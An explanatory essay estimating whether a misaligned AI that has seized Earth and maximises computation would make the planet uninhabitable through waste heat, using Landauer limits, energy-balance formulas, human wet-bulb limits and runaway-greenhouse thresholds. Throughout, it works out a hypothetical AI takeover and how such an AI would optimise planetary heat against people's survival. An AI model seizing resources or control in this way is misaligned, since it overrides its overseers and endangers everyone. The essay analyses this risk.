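# Whether a Misaligned AI Maximising Computation Would Make Earth Uninhabitable for Humans

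## The question, and how computing heats a planet

Computers turn almost all the energy they use into heat, and Earth can lose heat only by radiating it to space. Some writers on AI risk therefore conclude that an AI that took control of the planet and filled it with computers could heat it until people could no longer live there. They usually say the AI would "boil the oceans", often without giving a calculation. The phrase does not distinguish between outcomes that need very different amounts of heat.

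In the scenario assumed here, a misaligned AI has taken control of Earth, and nobody can switch it off or regulate it. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its makers and other people did not intend and would not accept. This one's goal is to do as much computation as possible. It is also heat-limited, meaning that it can obtain more energy and hardware but cannot remove more heat while keeping its machines cool enough to work. If it ran short of chips or electricity first, Earth's temperature would not limit its computation.

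Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that smarter-than-human AI would probably kill everyone. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page in the online supplement to their book on the subject, they write that the most likely outcome is that "the AI consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end". The AI could do this without malice, and it could kill people in many ways, most of which have little to do with temperature. The narrower question here is whether the warming would make Earth uninhabitable even if the AI did nothing else to people.

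### Three claims that people run together

The weakest claim, that the AI would warm Earth somewhat, is almost certain if it builds on Earth at all, since every data centre already warms the planet by a tiny amount.

A much stronger claim is that the AI would make Earth unliveable for humans. This would happen at temperatures far below boiling, because people die once the air is so hot and humid that sweating cannot cool them. Boiling the oceans would take far more heat.

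The technical literature sometimes merges the last two. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) defines a "Kelvin Limit" at which waste heat brings Earth's surface to 100 °C, and describes the planet as uninhabitable at that threshold. That is true, but humans would have died out long before. Showing that no AI could boil the oceans therefore doesn't show that people would survive. Nor is evidence that data centres warm the planet enough to show that anyone would die of it.

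### Why an AI might want so much computing power

The standard answer is instrumental convergence, the idea that certain means are useful for a very wide range of ends. *Institutional AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that only calculates digits of π. It would still have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources, because more machines produce more digits. Computing power seems especially widely useful, because an AI could use it to plan, design machines or run copies of itself, whatever its final goal.

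An agent can find something useful, though, without pursuing it regardless of the harm to others. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a critical examination of the idea, separates the modest claim that such means are useful from "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", in which agents pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Few people rob banks, for example, and the paper attributes this only partly to fear of getting caught. Most people also find the prospect of dominating the world rather unappealing.

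In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses decision theory to examine the claim that they will. He finds at least some truth in it, but thinks it may predict little, because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by power without knowing its final goals. He thinks the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which would include an AI that had already taken control of Earth. But an AI could want power without wanting to run every computation that the planet's heat budget allows, so the assumption that it would want that much computing needs to be tested.

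An AI that mainly wanted to expand into space might still have a use for Earth's energy. Yudkowsky argues in *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A* that consuming all the readily accessible energy on Earth's surface would let it begin colonising the universe slightly earlier. The argument depends largely on whether such a small head start would matter to the AI.

### One joule, from power plant to space

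A power plant that drives a turbine with hot steam typically releases one or two joules of waste heat, to a river or through a cooling tower, for every joule of electricity it generates. No engine can turn all of its heat into work. The largest possible share is 1 − T_C/T_H, where T_H is the absolute temperature of the steam and T_C that of the surroundings. With steam at 800 kelvin and a river at 300 kelvin, the limit is 62.5%, and real plants do worse. The same limit applies whether the heat comes from coal, uranium or a fusion reactor.

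A small part of the joule heats the power lines. The rest reaches the chip, where it charges and discharges transistors and pushes currents through resistance, which makes the chip's atoms vibrate faster. By the end of the calculation, practically the whole joule has become heat, with almost none of it stored in the answer.

Air or liquid coolant then carries the heat to a heat exchanger. Pumps, fans and power converters add some heat too. Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, estimate that such overheads multiply a facility's energy use by roughly 1.1 to 1.5. The exchanger releases all this heat into the outside air, a river or the sea. Where the system evaporates water, the vapour carries the heat upward and releases it when it condenses into cloud.

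Cooling a computer only moves its heat elsewhere on Earth, and a better coolant or a longer pipe into the sea doesn't change that. The heat leaves the planet when warmed air, land or water emits infrared light that gets past the greenhouse gases into space. Any surface that loses heat this way is a radiator, including Earth as a whole.

Energy that does useful work also ends up as heat, only later. A car's motion, for example, eventually warms its brakes and the air. Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, therefore set waste heat roughly equal to total energy use, and for computing the two are very nearly equal. Energy statistics can mislead on this point. In the foreword to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), the think tank Ember writes that two-thirds of global energy supply is "wasted as heat", a figure that leaves out the heat from the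 useful third.

### The least heat a computation can give off

Better chips give off less heat for each operation, and physics sets a floor. To erase a bit is to force it into a known state, say 0, whatever it was before. Two possible states become one, and the entropy lost from the memory has to turn up in the surroundings as heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum in 1961:

E = kT ln 2

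Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings, and ln 2 is about 0.693. *Deterministic Retrieval at Scale* (2026) puts this Landauer limit at 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) explains that the full amount applies to a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A computer with colder surroundings has a proportionally lower limit.

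Present hardware uses far more energy than this limit. The energies below come from Mamaluy and colleagues, and the right-hand column shows each one divided by the limit at 300 kelvin.

| Event | Energy in joules | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Practical floor for one reliable switching event in ordinary logic | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | about 140 |
| One switching of a state-of-the-art transistor | 3–5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 10,000–17,000 |
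| One multiplication and addition, logic circuits only | 10⁻¹³ to 5 × 10⁻¹² | 35 million to 1.7 billion |
| One operation in a complete AI accelerator system | 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.5–35 billion |

The lower two rows compare a whole operation with the erasure of a single bit. One multiplication and addition together involve thousands of switching events, so the gap per event is thousands of times smaller than those rows suggest, though still very wide. *Evolutionary design of thermodynamic logic gates and their heat emission* (Whitelam, 2026) gives 10⁴ to 10⁶ kT for a simple logic operation on today's chips and upwards of 10⁸ kT for floating-point arithmetic, which AI systems mostly do.

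Much of the excess comes from how chips store information. Ordinary memory stores each bit as a charge on a tiny capacitor, and *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory* (2026) attributes the gap from Landauer's bound largely to the heat from discharging those capacitors. Other designs could come much closer to the bound. Whitelam simulated a device that erases a bit with an error rate of about 0.2% and gives off 77 kT in total, about 110 times the bound, including heat from the parts that control the operation. The simulation covers only one very simple operation, but it suggests that much room for improvement remains.

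Such improvements reduce heat if the amount of computing stays fixed. A heat-limited AI that maximises computing would instead use them to compute more, giving off the same heat as before. Suppose it used one watt for each square metre of Earth's surface, about 510 terawatts (a terawatt, or TW, is a trillion watts). That power would support between 5 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁵ operations a second with today's accelerators, or about 1.8 × 10³⁵ bit erasures a second at the Landauer limit, and would warm the planet equally in both cases.

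### Earth's energy balance

How much Earth warms depends on the balance between the energy it takes in and the energy it radiates to space. If it takes in more than it radiates, it warms until the two match again.

At Earth's distance from the Sun, sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts to each square metre that faces the Sun directly. This quantity is called S. Earth intercepts a disc of sunlight with area πR², where R is its radius, but its surface area is 4πR², so the average over the globe is S/4, or 340 W/m². Clouds, ice and bright ground reflect a share A, the albedo, which is about 0.3. The remaining 238 W/m² warms the planet.

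Next comes Q, the waste heat from machines, also in watts per square metre averaged over the whole surface.

On the other side of the account is infrared light. A surface at absolute temperature T emits σT⁴, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m² per kelvin to the fourth power. At Earth's average of 288 kelvin (15 °C) that makes 390 W/m². Greenhouse gases absorb much of this and send part of it back down, so that only a fraction τ of the surface's emission counts as a net loss. To match the 238 W/m² coming in, τ has to be about 0.61. Balbi and Lingam put the pieces together as

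(S/4)(1 − A) + Q = τσT⁴

The heat Earth radiates to space grows with the fourth power of its temperature, so a small addition of heat warms the planet only slightly, by about 0.3 °C for each extra watt per square metre.

According to the Energy Institute, world energy supply passed 600 exajoules (6 × 10²⁰ joules) in 2025, an average of about 19 TW. Spread over Earth's surface of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ m², that makes Q just under 0.04 W/m² and the warming about a hundredth of a degree. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates the combined effect of greenhouse gases and other human influences at 3.10 W/m² for 2025, with a range of 2.35 to 3.83, up from 2.72 for 2019. That is about eighty times the waste heat, so waste heat accounts for very little of present-day global warming.

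The picture changes with scale. These figures treat all the energy as new heat and keep A and τ at their present values:

| Power use | Waste heat, Q | Warming from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 19 TW (today) | 0.04 W/m² | 0.01 °C |
| 1,900 TW | 3.7 W/m² | 1.1 °C |
| 19,000 TW | 37 W/m² | 11 °C |
| 190,000 TW | 370 W/m² | 77 °C |

The three claims involve levels of energy use roughly a factor of ten apart. Using a hundred times as much energy as today warms Earth somewhat. Using a thousand times as much brings the warming close to 12 °C, which could make large parts of the planet uninhabitable for humans, according to an estimate that Balbi and Lingam cite. Using ten thousand times as much raises the average surface temperature above 90 °C.

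The formula probably underestimates the warming. Warm air holds more water vapour, which reduces τ, and melting ice reduces A, so warming causes further warming. As a loose check, Balbi and Lingam put in 1.2 W/m², a projected value for the continental United States and western Europe in 2100, and got 0.36 °C, whereas detailed climate simulations had given 0.44 to 0.54 °C. The error could be enormous for the bottom row of the table. The formula also leaves out the time needed to reach the final temperature. The ocean slows surface warming by absorbing heat, and it took up about 91% of the excess heat between 1971 and 2018, according to Forster and colleagues.

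A hotter planet radiates more heat, so at present temperatures there is no maximum rate at which Earth can lose it. Only a much hotter and wetter atmosphere would limit that rate. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026), a speculative essay, therefore overstates the danger when it describes Earth's heat outlet as already working near its maximum capacity.

### New heat and redirected sunlight

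Q should include only heat that the surface would not have received anyway, so the source of the AI's electricity matters a great deal.

Coal, oil, uranium and the hydrogen that would fuel a fusion reactor hold energy that would otherwise remain stored. Releasing it adds heat to the planet, and as Nachtrieb and Smith explain, Earth must then become warmer to shed that extra heat. Most of today's waste heat comes from such fuels. DieselNet's *Energy Institute releases 2026 Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) gives shares of 86% for fossil fuels and 5.2% for nuclear power, about 91% together.

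Solar power adds hardly any heat to the planet. Sunlight that strikes a panel in the desert would mostly have warmed the sand anyway. The panel turns part of it into electricity, which becomes heat in wires and chips instead. The same goes for wind and hydropower, which sunlight drives.

It does change a little, because panels are darker than most of what they cover. Balbi and Lingam express the extra heat as

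Q_s = P × (A − A_s)/(1 − A_s)

where P is the power from the panels and A_s the panels' own albedo. For perfectly black panels and an albedo of 0.3, each joule of solar power adds 0.3 joules of heat, against a full joule or more from fuel.

That figure assumes panels that convert all the light they absorb, and Balbi and Lingam present it as a lower bound. Panels that convert a fifth need five joules of sunlight to make one joule of electricity. If the ground they cover used to reflect 30% of sunlight, they add 1.5 joules of heat that would otherwise have gone back to space. A steam plant with an efficiency of one-third releases three joules for the same electricity. On bright ground, present-day solar power therefore still adds about half as much heat as nuclear power, so Zhu and Zhu's claim that solar computing is "thermodynamically safe" is too strong. Over dark sea or forest, which reflect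 little, the extra heat is much closer to zero.

The larger difference is that solar panels on Earth can add only a limited amount of heat, equal at most to the sunlight the planet now reflects. Mirrors or collectors in space could exceed this limit by sending down light that would otherwise have missed Earth, but that light would warm the planet just as new heat from fuel does. A fusion-powered AI would not face this limit and could keep adding heat until its fuel ran out or its machines became too hot to run.

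## How much heat would make Earth uninhabitable

People have to shed body heat to survive. A resting adult produces about 100 watts of heat and, in hot weather, loses most of it by sweating. Sweat cools the skin as it evaporates, which happens more slowly in humid air. The wet-bulb temperature, which reflects both heat and humidity, is the reading on a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth with air blowing past it. Evaporation keeps this reading far below the air temperature when the air is dry, and the gap shrinks to zero as the air becomes saturated.

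### What the human body can withstand

Sherwood and Huber (2010), in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*, used physics to derive an upper limit on the heat humans can tolerate. The body's core stays near 37 °C, and the skin normally stays at 35 °C or below because it has to be cooler than the core for heat to flow outwards. An object cannot lose heat to air whose wet-bulb temperature is higher than its own temperature, even if the object is wet and the wind is strong. Body heat therefore builds up above a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, and people can endure that for only a few hours.

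Almost nowhere gets that hot today. In weather data for 1999–2008, Sherwood and Huber found no wet-bulb temperature above 31 °C, and the yearly peak in a typical place was 26 to 27 °C. Peaks in deserts were no higher than in the humid tropics, because desert air is so dry. Wet-bulb temperatures are probably limited because hot, humid air near the ground becomes buoyant and rises into storms, which cool the surface.

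They then ran a climate model with different amounts of carbon dioxide. Peak wet-bulb temperatures rose by only 0.75 °C for each degree of global warming, since the tropics warm more slowly than higher latitudes. The peaks would have to rise by 5 °C for some places to pass 35 °C, and by 8.5 °C for a typical place to reach it. Dividing by 0.75 gives about 7 and 11 °C of global warming. They conclude that at 7 °C, small zones would become too hot for the body to shed its heat, and that at 11 to 12 °C, those zones would spread to include most of the places where people now live. Balbi and Lingam's figure of 12 °C comes from this result.

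The first of these zones may appear sooner. *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* reports that later, more complete climate models produce wet-bulb temperatures of 35 °C around the Persian Gulf and in South Asia at 3 to 4 °C of global warming, though not every year.

The 35 °C limit is also very generous, because it applies to someone who is naked, soaked with water and resting in the shade in a gale. *Evaluating the 35°C wet-bulb temperature adaptability threshold for young, healthy subjects* (Vecellio, Wolf and colleagues, 2022) tested 24 volunteers aged 18 to 34 under more ordinary conditions in a heat chamber. Each swallowed a capsule that transmitted their core temperature, then pedalled at an effort similar to that of everyday tasks. Every five minutes the researchers slightly raised either the temperature or the humidity, until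 the volunteer's core temperature stopped holding steady and began to climb.

In humid air this happened at an average wet-bulb temperature of 30.6 °C, and in hot, dry air at about 26 to 28 °C. No volunteer reached 35 °C. Matthew Huber, who had helped propose the original limit, later explained the gap with two of the experimenters in *Why not 35°C?* (Vecellio, Huber and Kenney, 2024). The volunteers' skin had warmed to between 36 and 38.5 °C, their clothes slowed evaporation, and sweating levels off even when the body needs more cooling. The volunteers also lived in temperate Pennsylvania, so people who are used to heat might do better. The chamber had no sun and hardly any wind, and Vecellio and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how sun and wind together would change the result.

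A rising core temperature doesn't mean imminent death, and how fast it rises matters a lot. In *Validating new limits for human thermoregulation*, Meade, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) first found the wet-bulb temperature at which each of 12 volunteers' core temperature began to climb, which averaged about 32.3 °C. The volunteers then returned for sessions of up to nine hours above and below that point. At a wet-bulb temperature of 33.7 °C, their core temperatures rose continuously and many could not finish, according to the University of Ottawa's *New study validates lower limits of human heat tolerance*. The researchers projected heat stroke within ten hours. Core temperatures also rose at 30.9 °C, which was supposed to be safe, but so slowly that heat stroke would have taken more than a day.

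Computer models of the body give different limits for survival. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* gives wet-bulb limits of 25.8 to 34.1 °C for young adults and 21.9 to 33.7 °C for older ones, with the lower values in dry heat. *HomoTherm* compares four models and finds that three of them predict people can survive above 37 °C if they can sweat enough. Those three models allow skin temperature to rise, and warmer skin loses heat more easily. The strict physical limit may therefore be a little higher than Sherwood and Huber thought, but this tells us little about people who are clothed, working and limited in how much they can sweat.

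Real heatwaves kill at much lower values. *The existential risk space of climate change* notes deaths at wet-bulb temperatures below 28 °C in Europe in 2003 and Russia in 2010. Robert Meade told Harvard Magazine that most people who die in the heat die of heart and circulatory conditions, not heat stroke (*Why Heat Waves Make You Miserable*, 2025). These deaths show that heat is dangerous to the old and ill, but not that a whole population would die at 28 °C.

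If the practical limit is nearer a wet-bulb temperature of 31 °C than 35 °C, less global warming would be dangerous. A place that now peaks at 26 or 27 °C would reach 31 °C after roughly 6 °C of global warming, whereas it would take 11 °C to reach 35 °C. Most healthy adults would survive a few hours a year at 31 °C. But somewhere between 6 and 12 °C of warming, being outdoors in the hottest season would become deadly across most of the regions where people now live.

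### Ecosystems and food

People also depend on other species, some of which tolerate less heat than humans do. *Increases in humidity will intensify lethal hyperthermia risk for birds* reports that hornbills in a laboratory experiment lost their balance and coordination at a wet-bulb temperature of 31.7 °C.

Extinctions can also spread from one species to others that depend on it. Strona and Bradshaw (2018), cited by Balbi and Lingam, ran simulations that included these dependencies and concluded that rapid warming of about 6 °C might be enough to make global biodiversity collapse. Balbi and Lingam add that a couple of mass extinctions involved temperature changes of around 10 °C, and that Asseng and colleagues (2021) expect many species to suffer heat stress beyond that point.

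Earth has been that warm before, with mammals living on it. During the Paleogene, which began 66 million years ago, the global average was perhaps 10 °C higher than now. Sherwood and Huber calculate that wet-bulb temperatures in a typical place would then have peaked at 32 to 33 °C, somewhat below the limit for most mammals. Major groups of mammals were about ten times lighter on average in the early Eocene, part of that period, than in later, cooler times. Heat may have been one reason, since small bodies shed it more easily, but changes in food supply could also explain the difference. Warming caused by an AI would probably differ in its speed. If the AI built quickly, species might have only decades to evolve or move, where they had a very long time in the Paleogene.

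Farming could survive a collapse of biodiversity, because people live mainly on a few crops that they could plant elsewhere. Warming of 6 °C would push farming towards the poles, where there is less land and the soil is often poor. Sherwood and Huber doubt that air conditioning could protect farm workers or livestock from the heat. At 12 °C, hunger might kill more people than heat stroke, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence on how heat affects the human body, because deaths from hunger would depend on how fast farming could move.

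### From a moist greenhouse to boiling water

Earth would enter a moist greenhouse, in which it loses its water to space, at an average surface temperature of 330 K (57 °C), give or take 10 degrees. At present, a very cold layer of air freezes out nearly all the water in air rising into the stratosphere. *The Runaway Greenhouse* (Goldblatt and Watson, 2012) explains why this cold trap fails on a hotter planet. The cold layer moves up to where the air is thinner but stays about as cold, so water makes up a larger share of the air that gets through. When the surface warms from 290 to 330 K, the share of water in the stratosphere grows 21-fold. Sunlight splits the water molecules there, and their hydrogen escapes to space.

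A planet can permanently lose its oceans this way, but far too slowly to affect anyone alive at the time. Goldblatt and Watson estimate that losing an ocean would take a few hundred million years even in the hotter conditions of a runaway greenhouse. For humans, the danger of a moist greenhouse is the heat. An average of 57 °C in very humid air is more than 20 °C above the highest wet-bulb temperature that anyone could survive for long.

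The next threshold is 373 K (100 °C), the "Kelvin Limit" of Nachtrieb and Smith. The oceans would not boil at this temperature, because evaporated water would by then have doubled the atmospheric pressure, and water boils at a higher temperature under higher pressure. The pressure would keep rising as the planet heated, so "boiling the oceans" means evaporating them. According to Goldblatt and Watson, some liquid ocean would remain until 647 K (374 °C), where the difference between liquid water and steam disappears.

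The table converts these temperatures into waste heat, using Balbi and Lingam's formula with a starting temperature of 288 K, 238 W/m² of absorbed sunlight and present energy use of 19 TW. It assumes that the heat is new to the planet and that temperatures have settled.

| Threshold | Warming | Heat flux | Power | Multiple of present use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible collapse of biodiversity | 6 °C | 20 W/m² | 10,000 TW | 550 |
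| First zones above 35 °C wet-bulb | 7 °C | 24 W/m² | 12,000 TW | 640 |
| Most of today's population in such zones | 12 °C | 42 W/m² | 22,000 TW | 1,100 |
| Moist greenhouse (330 K) | 42 °C | 172 W/m² | 88,000 TW | 4,600 |
| Surface at 373 K | 85 °C | 432 W/m² | 220,000 TW | 12,000 |

### Why much less heat would be enough

The formula leaves out the further warming that extra water vapour and melting ice would cause. Climate scientists call such effects feedbacks and measure them together by estimating how much Earth would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Goldblatt and Watson put this warming at about 3 °C, with a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, kept 3 °C as its best estimate and narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4 °C.

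Doubling carbon dioxide disturbs Earth's energy balance by about 3.9 W/m². If that produces 3 °C of warming, each degree takes about 1.3 W/m², whereas the formula requires 3.3 W/m². Waste heat spread evenly over the globe should have roughly the same effect, watt for watt. The first zones above 35 °C would then appear at about 9 W/m². Warming of 6 °C would take about 8 W/m² (range 6 to 9), and warming of 12 °C would take about 16 W/m² (range 12 to 19). To make most inhabited regions lethal in the hot season, an AI would need about 420 times humanity's present energy use, rather than 1,100 times.

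Even this may be too optimistic for 12 °C, because feedbacks tend to strengthen as a planet gets hotter. At some point they cause a runaway greenhouse, in which the atmosphere cannot radiate as much heat as the planet receives.

The infrared light that leaves a steamy planet comes from high in the atmosphere, because water vapour absorbs nearly all the infrared emitted below. Once vapour makes up most of the air, the temperature of that high layer depends almost entirely on the conditions under which vapour condenses. Further warming at the surface adds steam underneath but barely changes the emitting layer, so the planet gets hotter without losing heat any faster. Warming stops only when the surface is hot enough to emit strongly at shorter wavelengths, which water vapour absorbs less well. Goldblatt and Watson estimate that this happens at around 1,400 K, far above the temperature at which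 the last liquid water disappears.

Most calculations of the maximum heat such an atmosphere can radiate fall between 280 and 310 W/m² (*The Tidal Venus Phenomenon*, 2026), although *Absence of a Runaway Greenhouse Limit on Lava Planets* (2025) mentions one result of 276 W/m². Earth now absorbs about 240 W/m² of sunlight, so 40 to 70 W/m² of waste heat could apparently start a runaway greenhouse. Goldblatt and Watson calculate a gap of 45 W/m² between absorbed sunlight and a limit of 285 W/m².

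That subtraction ignores the sunlight that water vapour absorbs. A warmer, wetter Earth reflects less sunlight and so starts closer to the limit. *Validation of Habitable Zone Limits with a New Radiative–Convective Equilibrium Climate Model* (Haqq-Misra, Wolf and Kopparapu, 2026) represents the whole planet as a single column of air. The column reached a limit of about 295 W/m² at a surface temperature near 325 K, which would require 1.071 times today's sunlight. Under today's sunlight, a planet in that state would absorb about 275 W/m² (295 ÷ 1.071), so only 20 W/m² would have to come from another source.

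Waste heat could push Earth past the runaway greenhouse limit. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* describes how tides that flex a planet's interior can heat it past the limit when starlight alone would not. Heat from machines at the surface should work in the same way. Carbon dioxide warms the surface but does not add to the energy that the planet has to radiate. Goldblatt and Watson therefore think greenhouse gases are unlikely to cause a runaway, though they do not rule it out, because hot, steamy atmospheres are poorly understood. In the simulations of *Climate Sensitivity, Sea Level, and Atmospheric CO2* (2012), no plausible human-made increase in greenhouse gases caused one. These results do not rule out a runaway caused by an AI's use of fusion power, which would add to the energy Earth has to radiate.

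The figure of 20 W/m² is probably too low. The column has no clouds, only a fixed allowance for them in the brightness of the ground, and its air is saturated with water vapour. Real air is drier in many places. Haqq-Misra and colleagues mention the dry subtropics, which an earlier researcher compared to "radiator fins" because they shed so much heat. Another reason for doubt is that in an older column model, Clima, the moist greenhouse occurs with only 1.6% more sunlight than today, or about 4 W/m² of added heat. Ordinary estimates of feedback would predict about 3 °C of warming from that, far less than 42 °C.

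In three-dimensional models, which include winds and dry regions, Earth can absorb somewhat more heat before a runaway greenhouse begins. *Abrupt climate transition of icy worlds* (2018) cites one in which the runaway begins when sunlight reaches about 1,500 W/m², compared with 1,360 today. The difference is roughly 25 W/m² of extra heat, averaged over the globe and excluding reflected sunlight. Nitrogen in the air might let Earth radiate more than the limit for a while, but *How does the background atmosphere affect the onset of the runaway greenhouse?* (2021) reports no consensus on whether this happens.

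Clouds are the largest unknown. Thick clouds could reflect enough sunlight to hold off a runaway greenhouse effect, but in some of the simulations that *Inner Edge Habitable Zone Limits Around Main Sequence Stars* (2024) reviews, they disappeared as the warming continued. The speed of heating may matter too. *First exploration of the runaway greenhouse transition with a GCM* (2023) compared simulated planets at the same surface temperature, 370 K, and found thinner cloud cover on those under stronger sunlight, because the surface had warmed faster than clouds could form. Clouds might therefore protect Earth less from an AI that added heat very quickly than from a slowly brightening Sun.

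A range of 20 to 60 W/m² seems reasonable for the start of a runaway greenhouse effect, though the threshold could be higher if clouds cooled the planet a great deal. The table gives the corrected figures.

| Threshold | Heat flux | Power | Multiple of present use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C of warming | about 8 W/m² | 4,000 TW | 210 |
| 12 °C of warming | about 16 W/m² | 8,000 TW | 420 |
| Start of a runaway greenhouse | perhaps 20–60 W/m² | 10,000–31,000 TW | 540–1,600 |

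The table has no row for the moist greenhouse because it would probably begin only slightly before the runaway. Haqq-Misra and colleagues put its start at 1.063 times today's sunlight, or about 17 W/m² of added heat.

Under the simple formula, bringing the surface to 100 °C takes ten times as much heat as making most inhabited regions lethal. After the correction, an AI that had reached the lethal level might need only a quarter more heat, and probably no more than four times as much, to start a process that ends with the oceans in the atmosphere. The process would still take a long time, because evaporating that much water requires an enormous amount of energy. When the limit is first reached in the column model, the air holds only enough water to cover the planet to a depth of 1.4 metres.

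### Where people might survive

A region can become too hot to live in outdoors without everyone there dying, and humanity can survive even if most regions become uninhabitable. The wet-bulb thresholds refer to the worst hours of the year. After 12 °C of warming, many places would still have mild winters, and people could spend the dangerous weeks in cooled buildings or move with the seasons.

Cold regions would be the simplest refuge, though some might not stay cool. In a simulation that Sherwood and Huber treat as equivalent to about 10 °C of global warming, even Siberia had wet-bulb peaks higher than any in today's tropics. Antarctica and high mountains should remain safer. Much of Antarctica would still be frozen, and most places within 45 degrees of the equator where the wet-bulb temperature now stays below 26 °C are more than 650 metres above sea level. People in these refuges would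 need land, seeds, tools and some fuel for the winter, but no cooling, so they could manage with very little energy. They would mainly need the AI to leave them and their land alone, which it might not do, since an AI limited by heat could use the same cold places for its machines.

A moist greenhouse would probably leave no natural refuge. Goldblatt and Watson expect the temperature difference between the equator and the poles to shrink and any year-round ice to melt. Mountains would help less than they do now, because very humid air cools more slowly with height.

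Survivors would then have to live in cooled shelters, but cooling them would take little energy. To move heat from a room at 25 °C to outside air at 57 °C, a perfect heat pump needs 0.11 joules of work per joule of heat. Real machines need several times as much, so removing the 100 watts of heat that one person gives off would take tens of watts. Heat that leaks in through the walls would also have to be removed.

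Growing food takes far more power. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy on average. If lamps and crops together turn 1% of the electricity into food, which is a rough but plausible figure, each person needs 10 kilowatts of lighting. All of that power becomes heat inside the shelter, which the heat pumps must also remove. A large, one-gigawatt nuclear reactor could light the crops for about 100,000 people. Lighting crops for eight billion people would take 80 terawatts, which is four times humanity's present energy use but only 1% of the power that would warm Earth by 12 °C. Edible microbes or synthetic food might need less power.

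A small group could therefore survive a moist greenhouse as long as its reactor, pumps and lamps kept working. It would need fuel and spare parts, and probably a factory to make them. Sherwood and Huber warn that reliance on air conditioning already makes power cuts life-threatening in extreme heat. A long power cut in these shelters would kill everyone inside. The group also couldn't easily hide from an AI that controlled the planet, because a shelter for 100,000 people would give off more than a gigawatt of heat. The group would need the AI to supply it with energy, or at least to let it keep its own supply.

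A runaway greenhouse would eventually make even a well-supplied shelter uninhabitable. The outside temperature would keep climbing past 374 °C, the last liquid water would disappear, and the shelter's cooling system and the surrounding rock would overheat.

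## Whether a heat-limited AI would want the planet hot, cold or dark

An AI would have a reason to push Earth past these thresholds only if a hotter planet let it compute more. That depends mainly on whether the AI first runs short of energy or of ways to get rid of its heat.

### Why heat can speed up computing

Suppose energy is plentiful and the AI has a radiator of fixed area A. The radiator sheds heat at a rate of AσT⁴, and erasing one bit costs at least kT ln 2, the Landauer limit. Dividing the first by the second gives the largest possible number of erasures per second:

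r = AσT³ / (k ln 2)

A hotter radiator lets the AI erase more bits per second, because heat loss rises faster with temperature than the energy needed for each erasure. Between 288 K and 373 K, heat loss rises 2.8-fold and the energy per erasure 1.3-fold, so the AI can erase 2.2 times as many bits. The erasure rate rises as the cube of the radiator's temperature (T³). Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, derives the same T³ law for machines that run on a star's light, with an extra factor of 4/3 because radiation carries away more entropy than heat flowing into a solid or liquid at the same temperature.

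An AI with a fixed supply of energy would instead compute more by running colder. With power P it can make up to P/(kT ln 2) bit erasures a second, so halving the temperature doubles the computation it can do. But a radiator at half the temperature needs sixteen times the area to shed the same heat. Wright calculates that a machine already using all of a star's light would gain only about 20% from doubling its mass. Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021) describes a computer that Greg Laughlin, Fred Adams and colleagues imagine building from the dust around a dying star. Its best temperature is 150 to 200 K, far above the 3 K of deep space, partly because a colder cloud would be so large that its parts could communicate only slowly.

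The two cases help to settle an argument under *Prediction*, a forum post claiming that any uncontrollable AI would turn Earth into a giant computer. A commenter objected that "you want your computers to be cold", that a sphere has the least surface for its volume, and that orbit around the Sun would suit computers better. The poster replied that Earth's surface would be a step on the way, perhaps powered by the planet's internal heat. The commenter seems right about an AI that can spread through the solar system, where it can build as much radiator area as it needs. On Earth's surface, area is scarce, so by the T³ law running hot is better. Internal heat would be a poor power source, though, because only about 47 TW reaches the surface naturally.

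### Sunlight and steam

The T³ law assumes that the radiator sheds only the computers' heat. Earth also has to shed 238 W/m² of absorbed sunlight, which takes up its whole capacity at 288 K. Under the simple energy-balance formula, a planet warmed to 300 K could also shed 42 W/m² of waste heat, and one warmed to 373 K could shed 432 W/m². Warming from 300 K to 373 K would therefore let the AI perform eight times as many erasures, so on a sunlit planet the incentive to add heat is much stronger than the T³ law suggests.

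Water vapour ends these gains long before 373 K. Once a runaway greenhouse begins, probably at 20 to 60 W/m² of waste heat, a higher temperature lets the AI shed almost no extra heat. The warming would stop only at around 1,400 K, which would destroy any electronics yet built. According to *The evolutionary divergence of Mars, Venus and Earth* (2024), the ground could begin to melt.

Boiling the oceans would therefore be a mistake for an AI that meant to keep computing on Earth's surface. It would do better to stop just short of a runaway greenhouse. That would do little to protect people, because about 16 W/m² is enough to make most inhabited regions lethal in the hot season, and the AI would compute most at a temperature above that point.

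### What chips can withstand

Chips tolerate hotter surroundings than people do. Parker (2026), in *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, writes that Nvidia's newest servers can run at full performance with coolant that enters at up to 45 °C and leaves at about 55 °C. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, simulated data centres in 57 cities across 19 climate zones. They found that if the coolant entered the racks at 49 °C, outdoor coolers that work like a car's radiator could cool it without refrigeration for at least 99.5% of the year in every zone.

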